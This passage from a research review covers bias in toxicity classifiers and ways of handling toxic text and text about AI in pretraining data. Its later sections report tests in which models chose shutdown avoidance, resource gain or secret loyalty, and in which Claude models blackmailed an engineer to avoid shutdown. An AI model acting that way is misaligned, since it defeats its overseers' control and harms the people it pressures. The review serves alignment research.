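The largest effect was for posts hostile to Black people, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". The higher people scored on a scale of racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts, with a correlation of -0.57. Conservatives also rated them as less racist on average. For posts in African American English the pattern reversed, but the correlation with racist beliefs in the first study was only 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation. White and Black raters didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found those posts.

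Sap and colleagues also checked whose judgments Perspective matched. On posts hostile to Black people, its scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of people low in them. Sap and colleagues conclude that Perspective underestimates such posts in much the way people high in racist beliefs do. The results don't fully support this conclusion, because the difference between the correlations just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and a correlation measures only how similarly two sets of ratings rank posts, not whether the scores are too low. The low correlations do suggest that Perspective was a poor guide to racism in these posts, as judged by either group.

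A developer who hires raters therefore also chooses, often unknowingly, whose sense of offence the classifier will learn. Someone could deliberately slant the classifier by selecting certain raters, without changing the written definition of toxicity.

### Other languages and newer classifiers

Perspective covers 18 languages, and the same score doesn't mean the same thing in each. Nogara and colleagues found in *Toxic bias* (2025) that it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A developer who removed everything above 0.5 would delete the English insult and keep the Hindi one. One word can't establish how well Perspective handles Hindi, but it shows why developers need to test a threshold separately in each language.

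Newer classifiers can be more accurate. In *Optimus* (2025), a classifier built on the language model LLaMA-2-Chat outperformed Perspective, which had an average F1 of 70% on two kinds of toxic text, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service. These averages don't show whether the remaining errors still fall mostly on the same groups, though the audits of newer filters and guardrails suggest they often do.

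Some replacements also inherit Jigsaw's choices. Detoxify, a popular open classifier, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Guardrails such as Llama Guard let developers write the definition of harm into the instructions. This avoids a fixed definition, but it makes the definition just as easy to narrow or slant.

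### What detoxification did to models

Two 2021 studies traced these biases from the classifier into language models. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to make GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, less toxic. In one, they fine-tuned the model on harmless comments. The other three left its weights unchanged and used a classifier or a second model to steer or select its output. All four relied on comments that Jigsaw had published with toxicity labels.

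Xu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities, such as "gay" or "Muslim". They also compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so a difference in topic can't explain the result. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American English versions. With a second steering method at high strength, it was nearly 400 times as high.

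That extreme figure comes from applying one method very strongly, but people noticed a difference at ordinary settings too. Crowdworkers compared continuations by the original and detoxified models for 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models wrote less toxic text, but they strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African American English. A speaker of the dialect might therefore have to switch to standard English to get a useful answer.

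Welbl and colleagues filtered C4 with Perspective before training on it and found a similar unevenness, with predictions worsening more for text by or about some groups. They set the threshold at 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and even the loosest setting removed 15% of the pages. The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting web text in general, leaving it about as good as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. A toxicity classifier built on the filtered model's internal representations was slightly less accurate, with an F1 of 0.73 instead of 0.78.

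The filtering worked by Perspective's measure. The share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 17% with the strictest filter. It fell to 1% when Welbl and colleagues also filtered the output and steered the model as it generated text.

### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Such numbers are hard to interpret when one tool both cleans the data and grades the model. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 prejudiced documents, 700 openly abusive and 300 politely worded, and the classifier catches only the abusive ones. After filtering, the classifier flags nothing in the corpus, although 300 prejudiced documents remain. A model can learn polite prejudice from them and still pass a test that uses the same classifier. The test also can't show that the filter removed harmless documents, because a model that never mentions gay people gets a perfect toxicity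 score on the subject.

To avoid filtering and grading with the same classifier, Welbl and colleagues used a separate one to filter the model's output. They still used Perspective to filter the training data, because it most closely matched the automatic test. As a check, they had people rate 300 continuations from each model. The raters agreed that the detoxified models were less toxic, so the improvement was real. But the raters followed instructions adapted from Perspective's, so they were testing how well Perspective applies its own definition of toxicity. Their ratings would not have revealed harms outside that definition, such as stereotypes that appear only across many outputs.

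The raters also found that when strongly detoxified models wrote continuations that scored above 0.75, most were false positives. Much of this could be simply because these models write fewer toxic texts, so false positives make up a larger share of the high scores. A developer who keeps trying to lower the score at that point is mostly training the model to avoid the classifier's mistakes.

Many of those mistakes involved identity terms. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". By Perspective's scores, the model was also more likely to produce toxic text after prompts in African American English (22%) than in white-aligned English (14%). Human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity for both, though they rated only 100 samples per dialect. A developer who relied on the automatic test might filter even more African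 American English to fix a gap that human raters didn't find.

### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will stop working after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with moving to another service. Jigsaw says that AI capabilities have evolved, that there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and that it wants to take on new challenges. This explanation is plausible for website moderators, who can now use general language models, but researchers were still relying on Perspective this year. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) used it to grade a detoxified GPT-2, and listed Perspective's possible bias against African American English as a limitation.

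Perspective was causing problems for research well before Jigsaw announced its closure. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, and *Something Just Like TRuST* reports that it sometimes did so without notice. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) concludes that such changes can seriously affect reproducibility, and urges caution in comparing scores across studies. Welbl and colleagues, for example, compared their own models' results with GPT-2 scores taken from a 2020 paper. If Jigsaw changed Perspective in between, that could explain part of the difference. A filtering rule such as "remove everything above 0.1" also selects different pages after each update, and nobody outside Jigsaw can go back to the old version.

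After the closure, outsiders won't be able to repeat the old measurements. Researchers have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which can be used for comparison but not to score a new model's output. Outsiders also can't determine why Perspective treated some groups differently, because Jigsaw hasn't published enough about who the raters were and what they were told. Jigsaw could still release the old models and its rating guidelines. Without them, research that used Perspective depends on one company's decisions, which no one else can examine.

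These are good reasons for researchers to run their own tool, with fixed versions and public labels, but weaker reasons to give up on a common standard. Such a tool would also need long-term funding. Perspective was free, so small research groups could use the same measure as Google, and its average scores for different models broadly followed human ratings. Jigsaw also published training comments and tests for bias, which is partly why Perspective's faults are better known than those of closed competitors. If each developer now writes its own instructions for a language model to judge toxicity, it can correct errors faster and fit the definition to its product, but outsiders will find it harder to compare the safety of different companies' models.

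## Toxic text in pretraining, removed, labelled or kept

Developers remove toxic text from pretraining data because they expect a model to imitate its training data. Welbl and colleagues found that removal reduces toxic output but also makes the model somewhat worse at handling text by and about minorities. Other researchers have since compared removal with labelling the toxic text, rewriting it, training the model against it, or adding more of it. They disagree on whether removal is the best choice, and nearly all their results come from small models.

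### Deleting toxic text

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the training data. For the toxicity tests they used C4 without its blocklist and the Pile, an open collection of web text, books, code and research papers. They scored every document with Perspective and removed those above a threshold that they varied from a lenient 0.95 to a strict 0.3.

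On C4, the most lenient filter removed about 2% of the data and made no difference to how much toxic text the model wrote. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data and cut toxic generation by 35%, averaged over three tests. A threshold of 0.3 removed 39% of the data and cut toxic generation by 52%. The model trained on the data filtered at 0.3 still had a toxicity rate of 55% on toxic prompts, down from 85% without filtering. On the Pile, the strictest filter removed about as much text but cut toxic generation by only 31%.

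Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each filtered model to recognise hate speech and tested it on four datasets. Scores fell by 1.8% on average with the 0.5 threshold and by 5.2% with the 0.3 threshold. Most of the larger drop came from two datasets that people had written to fool classifiers. The smaller drop may be noise, because the researchers trained each model only once and report two different scores, 91.2 and 93.1, for an unfiltered C4 model on one of the tests.

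Question answering also got worse, by 2.7% on average with the strictest filter. Having less text to learn from can't fully explain the drop, although Longpre and colleagues say it could. When they used an inverse filter to remove the *least* toxic 8% of C4, the model also had less text, but it was 1.7% better at answering questions and 1.4% better at recognising hate speech. It also wrote 16% more toxic text.

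One reason may be that some toxic text is of good quality. Of the sources in the Pile, books contained the most profanity and sexual content, but they also scored well for quality. Filtering C4 for quality raised toxic generation by 7% to 11%, so quality and toxicity filters may partly counteract each other. However, removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation, by about 10%, and nobody has explained why both kinds of filtering had this effect.

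### A fixed percentage in every language

Longpre and colleagues worked only in English. A developer who filters several languages also has to decide how scores compare across them. For Apertus, Hernández-Cano and colleagues avoided the comparison by removing the top-scoring 5% in each of nine languages. A single threshold would have been consistent only if a given score meant the same thing in every language, which wasn't true of Perspective. But removing a fixed percentage treats every language as having the same share of text worth removing.

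Suppose that two languages have 100,000 documents each, of which 2,000 are toxic in the first and 10,000 in the second, and that the classifiers rank them perfectly by toxicity. Removing the most toxic 5% of each language's documents takes all 2,000 toxic documents from the first, along with 3,000 harmless ones. In the second, it takes 5,000 toxic documents and leaves 5,000, so about 5.3% of the remaining documents are toxic. The model then learns from toxic text only in the second language, even though neither classifier made a mistake.

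Such differences may arise because one language's web text comes mostly from forums and another's from newspapers or government sites. The rule limits how much text any language can lose, which helps most where text is scarce. A developer could keep that limit but set better percentages by having native speakers label a random sample of text in each language. The nine classifiers miss nearly all of the 1,811 languages in the Apertus data, but probably a much smaller share of the text.

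### Labelling it instead

Deleting a toxic document also deletes whatever else it contains. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) instead kept all the text and labelled it. The researchers trained very small models, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens from the Pile. Detoxify scored each sentence for toxicity, and a program put a "good" tag in front of sentences below a threshold and a "bad" tag in front of the rest.

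To the model, a tag is just another token. During training it learns to predict each sentence from the tag and the text before it, so it learns one style of writing that follows "good" and another that follows "bad". When someone uses the model, the software inserts the "good" tag first, and the model continues as text usually did after that tag. For an ideal model,

P(sentence | good) = P(good | sentence) × P(sentence) / P(good).

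The classifier gives every sentence one tag or the other, so P(good | sentence) is 1 or 0. An ideal model would therefore never write a sentence that the classifier flags, and would write all others in their original proportions.

The model also learns the classifier's errors. Suppose that in the training data, remarks about some group are followed by a friendly sentence 70 times and an abusive one 30 times. The classifier flags 27 of the abusive sentences and, by mistake, 14 of the friendly ones. That leaves 56 friendly and 3 abusive sentences with a "good" tag, so with that tag the model writes an abusive sentence about 5% of the time instead of 30%. But it also avoids the kinds of friendly sentence that the classifier wrongly flags. If the classifier is biased against identity terms, as Perspective was, labelling affects what the model writes much as deletion would, although the model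 has still been trained on the flagged sentences.

Labelling lowered the average toxicity of the model's writing, as scored by Detoxify, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues also tried deleting the toxic text, which reduced toxicity almost as much but made the model worse on general language tests. The labelled model did about as well on those tests as one trained normally, though its writing was somewhat less varied. The toxicity scores have a usual weakness, since Detoxify both labelled the data and scored the result.

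Labelling worked best when it began at the start of training. Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the tags after models had trained normally on half or 90% of the data. Both models stayed more toxic than one that had seen tags throughout. The researchers then had another language model write increasingly effective provocations over ten rounds. The model labelled from the start stayed far less toxic than the normally trained one, but its toxicity rose with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

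The tags also make the model easy to misuse. Anyone who controls the software can insert the "bad" tag instead and get the style of writing the developer wanted to avoid.

### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined rewriting with a different kind of tag, in models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers scored each web page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the higher score was used so that fewer harmful pages would be missed. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations, adding warnings and explanations. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request, and a language model then turned these dialogues into short articles with a moral.

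All the models then received the same assistant training, including examples of refusing harmful requests, after which almost none of them complied with such requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can erode safety training. This table shows each model's attack success rate after that fine-tuning, which is the share of harmful requests it complied with. From the third row on, each row adds something to the one above.

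| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral articles added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added | about 8% |

The warning tag works differently from Korbak and colleagues' pair of tags. During pretraining, a program inserts it at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text and never in safe text, so the model learns to predict the tag when text is becoming harmful. When the model answers a question, the software keeps several possible continuations going at once and, in effect, uses the model as its own toxicity classifier. At each step, it discards the half of the continuations for which the model gives the warning tag the highest probability of coming next, then keeps the most likely of the rest.

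The timing of the warning tag mattered, as it had with Korbak and colleagues' tags. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in post-training, the attack success rate after the mathematics training was about 30%.

The safer models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general benchmarks, all averaging about 43%. The effect on helpfulness is less clear. Maini and colleagues report a modest increase in needless refusals in one place, but in another they find no increase on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful.

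Rewriting can also change a model's values much more directly than deletion, because it adds a point of view. The rewritten collection has about 100 billion tokens, all written by a model instructed to explain why sensitive ideas are sensitive. A page can qualify for rewriting just by touching on religion, because the scoring instructions give 2 points for a brief mention of political or religious beliefs. They give 1 point for mild swearing and 4 for a sentence that calls for overthrowing the government on the grounds that everyone in it is corrupt and uncaring.

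Rewriting can also lose facts. In one example from Maini and colleagues, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, becomes a conversation in which a child asks a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees. The excerpt they print clearly condemns racism but leaves out the town and the year.

### Choosing text by its effect on the model

Filters and tags depend on what a text says. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, chose text by its estimated effect on the model's behaviour instead. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if some piece of training text counted slightly more, without retraining the model to find out. In essence, the score for a token is

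score = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the model's loss on that token and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. Together, −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if the token counted more. The vectors g_toxic and g_safe are the directions of change that make sample toxic and harmless continuations more likely. A high score means that learning the token pushes the model towards toxic writing more than towards harmless writing. Subtracting g_safe matters because common words such as "the" help a model write text of every kind.

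Coalson and colleagues first tried an ordinary influence score, which rates whole documents, and deleted the highest-scoring documents. Deleting up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half the data reduced toxicity by a third but made the model noticeably worse at language. They then scored single tokens instead and selected up to 2% of all tokens. They kept these tokens in the data but reversed the training signal for them, so that training made the model less likely to produce them.

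They compared this method with four others on a model with a billion parameters. Two deleted toxic text, identified by either a word list or Detoxify. The third was DPO, and the fourth was reward-augmented decoding, which uses a second model to steer the output word by word. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, according to two classifiers. One of them, ToxiGen-RoBERTa, specialises in implicit toxicity, such as stereotypes in polite language. Lower perplexity is better.

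| Method | Toxic by Detoxify | Toxic by ToxiGen-RoBERTa | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 56.3% | 18.7 |
| Deletion by word list | 44.8% | 45.5% | 18.5 |
| Deletion by Detoxify | 35.7% | 41.0% | 18.6 |
| DPO | 43.3% | 40.6% | 19.1 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 13.8% | 27.8% | not reported |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 23.0% | 22.2 |

IF-Guide came out best on both measures, but the size of its lead depends on the classifier. It cut toxicity about ninefold by Detoxify's scores and 2.4-fold by the other classifier's. Detoxify had also selected the sample toxic texts for the influence scores, so the second figure is probably fairer.

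The treated model's perplexity was worse than the 20.8 scored by an untreated model less than half its size. Coalson and colleagues blame the small amount of training data, a billion tokens, and expect less damage at larger scale. They avoided most of the damage by applying the method to models that had already finished ordinary pretraining. Toxicity fell nearly as much, and perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%.

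The formula is not specific to toxicity. A developer could replace the toxic samples with statements of a political opinion and train the model away from text that supports that opinion. An outsider who compared the corpus before and after would find no documents missing.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead added toxic text to the pretraining data. They trained models with a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of the total, while the amount of C4 stayed the same. They trained each version twice.

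Their reasoning starts from how models store concepts. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j,

where each v is the direction of a concept, scaled to length 1. At 0, a developer can suppress the concept without affecting any other. At 1, the concept shares its direction with another, and suppressing one suppresses both. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than common ones, and adding more examples of them reduced the gap. If toxicity works the same way, a model that has seen little toxic text will store it mixed up with other things,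 and correcting it will do more damage.

The evidence from the larger models is less direct. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, a component that combines information from different words. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the one trained with none, but more of its heads reached high accuracy. This helps with activation steering, which shifts the activity of a few selected heads away from toxicity while the model writes.

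Without any correction, the model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 out of 100 compared with 41.4 on ToxiGen, a benchmark of statements about minority groups. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic, scoring 16.3 compared with 36.3, and the two models predicted ordinary text almost equally well. DPO also worked better on the 4chan model (27.5 compared with 38.9), but supervised fine-tuning worked only slightly better (37.6 compared with 39.3). With steering, the benefit of adding 4chan text was largest at 10% and shrank at higher percentages.

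On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage nearly disappears when general ability falls by about the same amount in both models. The 4chan model scored 14.3 with medium steering, at a loss of 2.85, and the clean model scored 13.3 with strong steering, at a loss of 2.88. Li and colleagues had trained their classifiers on ToxiGen texts, which may be why the gains were larger on that benchmark.

They also ran an automated attack that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 requests against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

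None of these tests measured the models' opinions. The 4chan text came from the forum's "politically incorrect" board, and a model could pick up the board's politics while learning to express them politely. Attitudes are harder to filter out than specific knowledge because they appear in so much ordinary text, and a toxicity score wouldn't reveal them.

### Whether a model must know harm to avoid it

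Li and colleagues' results seem to support a common argument against filtering, that a model needs examples of harm in its training data to learn to avoid it. How strong this argument is depends on what the model is supposed to do.

Some exposure to toxic text does help a model recognise it, which matters to anyone who wants to build a moderation tool on top of the model. Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered model was worse at this task, and Li and colleagues' models got better at it with more 4chan text. But the decline was modest until the filter removed more than a third of the data. Even the strictest filter left plenty of text that discusses abuse, and no experiment here tested a model that knew nothing about harm.

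A model doesn't seem to need exposure to toxic text to avoid writing it. The models that had seen the least toxic text also wrote the least. Coalson and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that a model needs a strong internal concept of toxicity before anyone can control its toxicity. On prompts where an ordinary model was about to write a toxic word, they found that the IF-Guide model gave such words almost no probability at any layer. A smaller IF-Guide model also resisted automated attacks better, producing toxic text in 22% of cases, compared with about 40% for the ordinary and DPO models. However, IF-Guide models do read toxic text during training, so they aren't ignorant of it.

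Maini and colleagues make the argument most directly about refusing harmful requests. The model trained only on the safest pages complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the unfiltered model, and they conclude that it had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. But the filtering removed far more than harmful text, including mild swearing and passing mentions of politics, so the loss of something else may have mattered. The unfiltered model also complied with more than a third of the requests despite having seen plenty of harmful text. The big improvements came after Maini and colleagues added examples of people explaining or refusing harmful things, so a model may learn more from seeing a good response to harmful text than from seeing the text itself.

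These conclusions may not all hold for larger models. The largest model in any of the experiments had 2.8 billion parameters, and the training sets ranged from 1 billion tokens to several hundred billion, compared with up to 5.9 trillion for Olmo 3. A larger model might form a clear concept of toxicity from the little toxic text that a filter misses, and adding 4chan text would then not help. Li and colleagues don't claim that 10% is the right share for other models, and recommend that developers find the best share by experiment.

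The post-training was also much simpler than what current assistants receive. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned their models on single tasks, and Korbak and colleagues mostly tested models with no post-training. Li and colleagues used general instruction and preference datasets, and Maini and colleagues used supervised examples. None of them reports results for reinforcement learning, which might shrink or widen the differences caused by the pretraining data.

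For now, a developer's best choice probably depends on who will control the finished model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can insert a tag or apply steering on every request, so it can keep toxic text in the training data and benefit from what the model learns from it. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can turn those protections off, and a model trained with Li and colleagues' method is then more toxic than one trained on clean data. Deletion and IF-Guide change the weights themselves, so users can't switch them off, although further training could still undo some of the effect.

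## Writing about AI, filtered out or added

Web text includes a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. Unlike other text, it describes the role that the finished model will play. If much of it shows AI systems lying or resisting shutdown, a model trained on it may learn to expect this behaviour from an AI assistant, and then behave that way once a developer turns it into one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

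Anthropic's *persona selection model* suggests how this could happen. To predict text well, a model must produce realistic dialogue and characters, and some of the characters in its training data are AI systems. A model's alignment prior is the mix of good and bad behaviour it shows when asked to act as an AI assistant before any post-training.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test of the idea. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters whose training differed mainly in its text about AI. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. One model had unfiltered text, and another had text with most references to AI removed. Two more had the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly. Each model cost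 about $35,000 to train, and the team could not afford to repeat the runs.

### A blocklist for AI

The blocklist has two rules. The first flags any document that contains any of 221 terms, including the names of fictional AIs such as HAL 9000, the names of AI companies and safety organisations, and technical terms such as "LLM". The second flags any document that contains both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "AI" or "robot", and any of 336 other terms, such as "kills", "dangerous" or "extinction". The two terms don't have to be near each other.

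Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents, 230 of which showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people. They wanted a list that caught all 230 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. The final list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. They repeated some of the remaining documents to keep the total the same.

Such a broad list also removes a lot of text that has nothing to do with AI behaving badly. "Machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers" were among the terms that most often triggered it, though "transformers" can also mean electrical equipment. The second rule could remove a long article because it mentions a robot vacuum cleaner in one paragraph and a dangerous road in another. The flagged documents include a news report on a public meeting about military ethics, a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement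 for a free networking course, and an article that praises AI for helping to diagnose cancer before it warns against some other uses.

Tice and colleagues accepted these errors because they wanted to know whether text about AI matters at all, and they consider the list unsuitable for real products. Because of the errors, any improvement in the filtered model's behavior could come from removing stories about bad AI or from removing writing about AI in general.

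### What the models chose

The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes an AI system in a difficult situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. The misaligned action would help with almost any goal, for example by avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values.

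Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook. Tice and colleagues generated synthetic documents only for the article questions, averaging about 2,800 good examples and 2,800 bad ones per question. The textbook questions test whether the effect extends to situations without matching documents.

On the article questions, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering cut this to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI instead cut it to 9%. On the textbook questions, the figures were 40%, 22% and 6%. Adding these documents lowered the rate much more than filtering did on both sets, and doing both lowered it to 4% on each. Adding documents about misbehaving AI raised the rate to 51% on the article questions but left it at 40% on the textbook questions.

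Some of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models may come from the test's format. Tice and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest tendency to favour one position, which pushes its score towards 50%. But this can't plausibly explain the whole gap. A model with a true rate of 31% would score 45% only if it answered by position on about three quarters of the questions, which would mean picking the same position almost 90% of the time. On most prompts, the models picked the first option between 40% and 60% of the time.

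### What survived post-training

All the models then received the same post-training, SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. Tice and colleagues also trained versions with the synthetic documents added only late, either during midtraining or in an extra billion tokens after it. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the article questions. The last column is for models told to act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

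| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good examples added in midtraining | 6% | 14% |
| Good examples added at the very end | 1% | 9% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad examples added in midtraining | 67% | 42% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 43% |

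Post-training more than halved the benefit of filtering, from 14 percentage points to 6. The benefit of adding good examples throughout training fell by less than a third, from 36 points to 25. The results on the textbook questions were similar.

Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples throughout ended up with a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered one, 21% compared with 34%. Tice and colleagues suggest an explanation like the one Li and colleagues gave for adding 4chan text, that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for post-training to target. But the model's misalignment rate had already dropped sharply early in midtraining, before post-training began, while it was still training on bad examples at the same rate as before. Tice and colleagues could not explain why. The result comes from only one run, so it could also be a fluke. It is a poor reason to add such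 documents, especially as the models trained on them late ended up worse than the unfiltered one.

Adding good examples late in training matters more in practice, because a developer can try it on an existing model without repeating pretraining. Tice and colleagues report that adding them in midtraining, roughly the last tenth of training before post-training, captures most of the benefit. After post-training, models given good examples only in midtraining showed about four fifths of the full improvement when the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, but only about half when it contained no description. Adding the examples at the very end gave at least nine tenths of the improvement with either prompt. Both late versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text as adding it throughout.

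The improvement also persisted after further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming exercises. It didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow from fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to 45% when the team added the good examples throughout training, and to 47% when it added them late.

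### Tests that resemble the training documents

Tice and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice questions are a simplistic test and that their models are too small for realistic tasks with software tools. They checked the questions by giving them to GPT-5.2, a much stronger OpenAI model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the questions have clear answers, but it also shows that a capable model can give either answer on request, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model will act.

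OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 also scored low, though neither had trained on the synthetic documents. With the same helpful, honest and harmless prompt, OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time, slightly less than the best of the models trained on unfiltered text and good examples. Olmo 3 chose it 13% of the time. Both are much more capable than Tice and colleagues' models, so the comparison is imperfect, but the documents might add less to a model that already has thorough training.

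The synthetic documents also describe the same situations as the article questions, so a model could do well by remembering what the AI did in each one. The results on the textbook questions are good evidence against this explanation, since none of the documents were written for those questions. But the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and both sets cover much the same risks.

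Tice and colleagues tried adding fiction with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. This fiction matched the test less closely than the documents about specific situations, and it helped far less. The researchers suggest that most of a novel is plot and scenery, or that a small model can't apply the lessons of everyday stories to high-stakes decisions. The result also fits the simpler explanation that the main documents worked because they resembled the test.

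### Larger models and more realistic tasks

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's 2025 reasoning models. One copy of the model trained on 230,000 of the good examples, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning, but received no safety training.

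On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. In more realistic conversations, including ones based on ChatGPT traffic that tends to elicit deception, the copies trained on good and bad examples usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither. The copy trained on good examples behaved better in a blackmail scenario, while the copy trained on bad examples scored better on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acts through software tools, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

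OpenAI suggests that training on stories about alignment failures, however they end, may help a model learn good behaviour from reinforcement learning. The documents may also have made the models better at detecting that they were being tested. Either way, the results give little support to the idea that a model simply copies the AI characters in its training data. But the results come from one set of documents and one training recipe, and OpenAI remains interested in other versions of the method.

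Anthropic has had more success and uses the method in its products. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios in which Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about AI characters who live up to it. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the drop wasn't just due to memorizing the right answer. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

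Anthropic has applied the techniques in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It changed its post-training at the same time, so the good behaviour of those models doesn't show how much the documents contributed.

The two companies may have gotten different results because they used different documents and training. Anthropic's documents explain why a particular character behaves as it does, and its later training reinforces that character. OpenAI used short accounts of AI systems in general and deliberately left out safety training.

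In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found evidence that later training matters a great deal. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented task, choosing which crew to send on a trading voyage. They trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time.

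Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The replacements totalled fewer than 100,000 tokens but outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. The charter models now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46% of the time.

Models also learned rules only weakly from the documents when no later example demonstrated them. In the largest model, the documents raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%, whereas the model fully learned the five rules that the examples demonstrated. In a separate test, after reinforcement learning without written reasoning, a smaller model trained on documents about the charter was only 8 percentage points more likely to follow it than a model trained without them.

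Tice's co-author Kyle O'Brien has reported modestly positive results from follow-up work on this weakness. The work aims to keep a model's good character intact when post-training accidentally rewards bad behaviour. O'Brien doesn't consider the approach ready for production.

### Whether to remove text about AI

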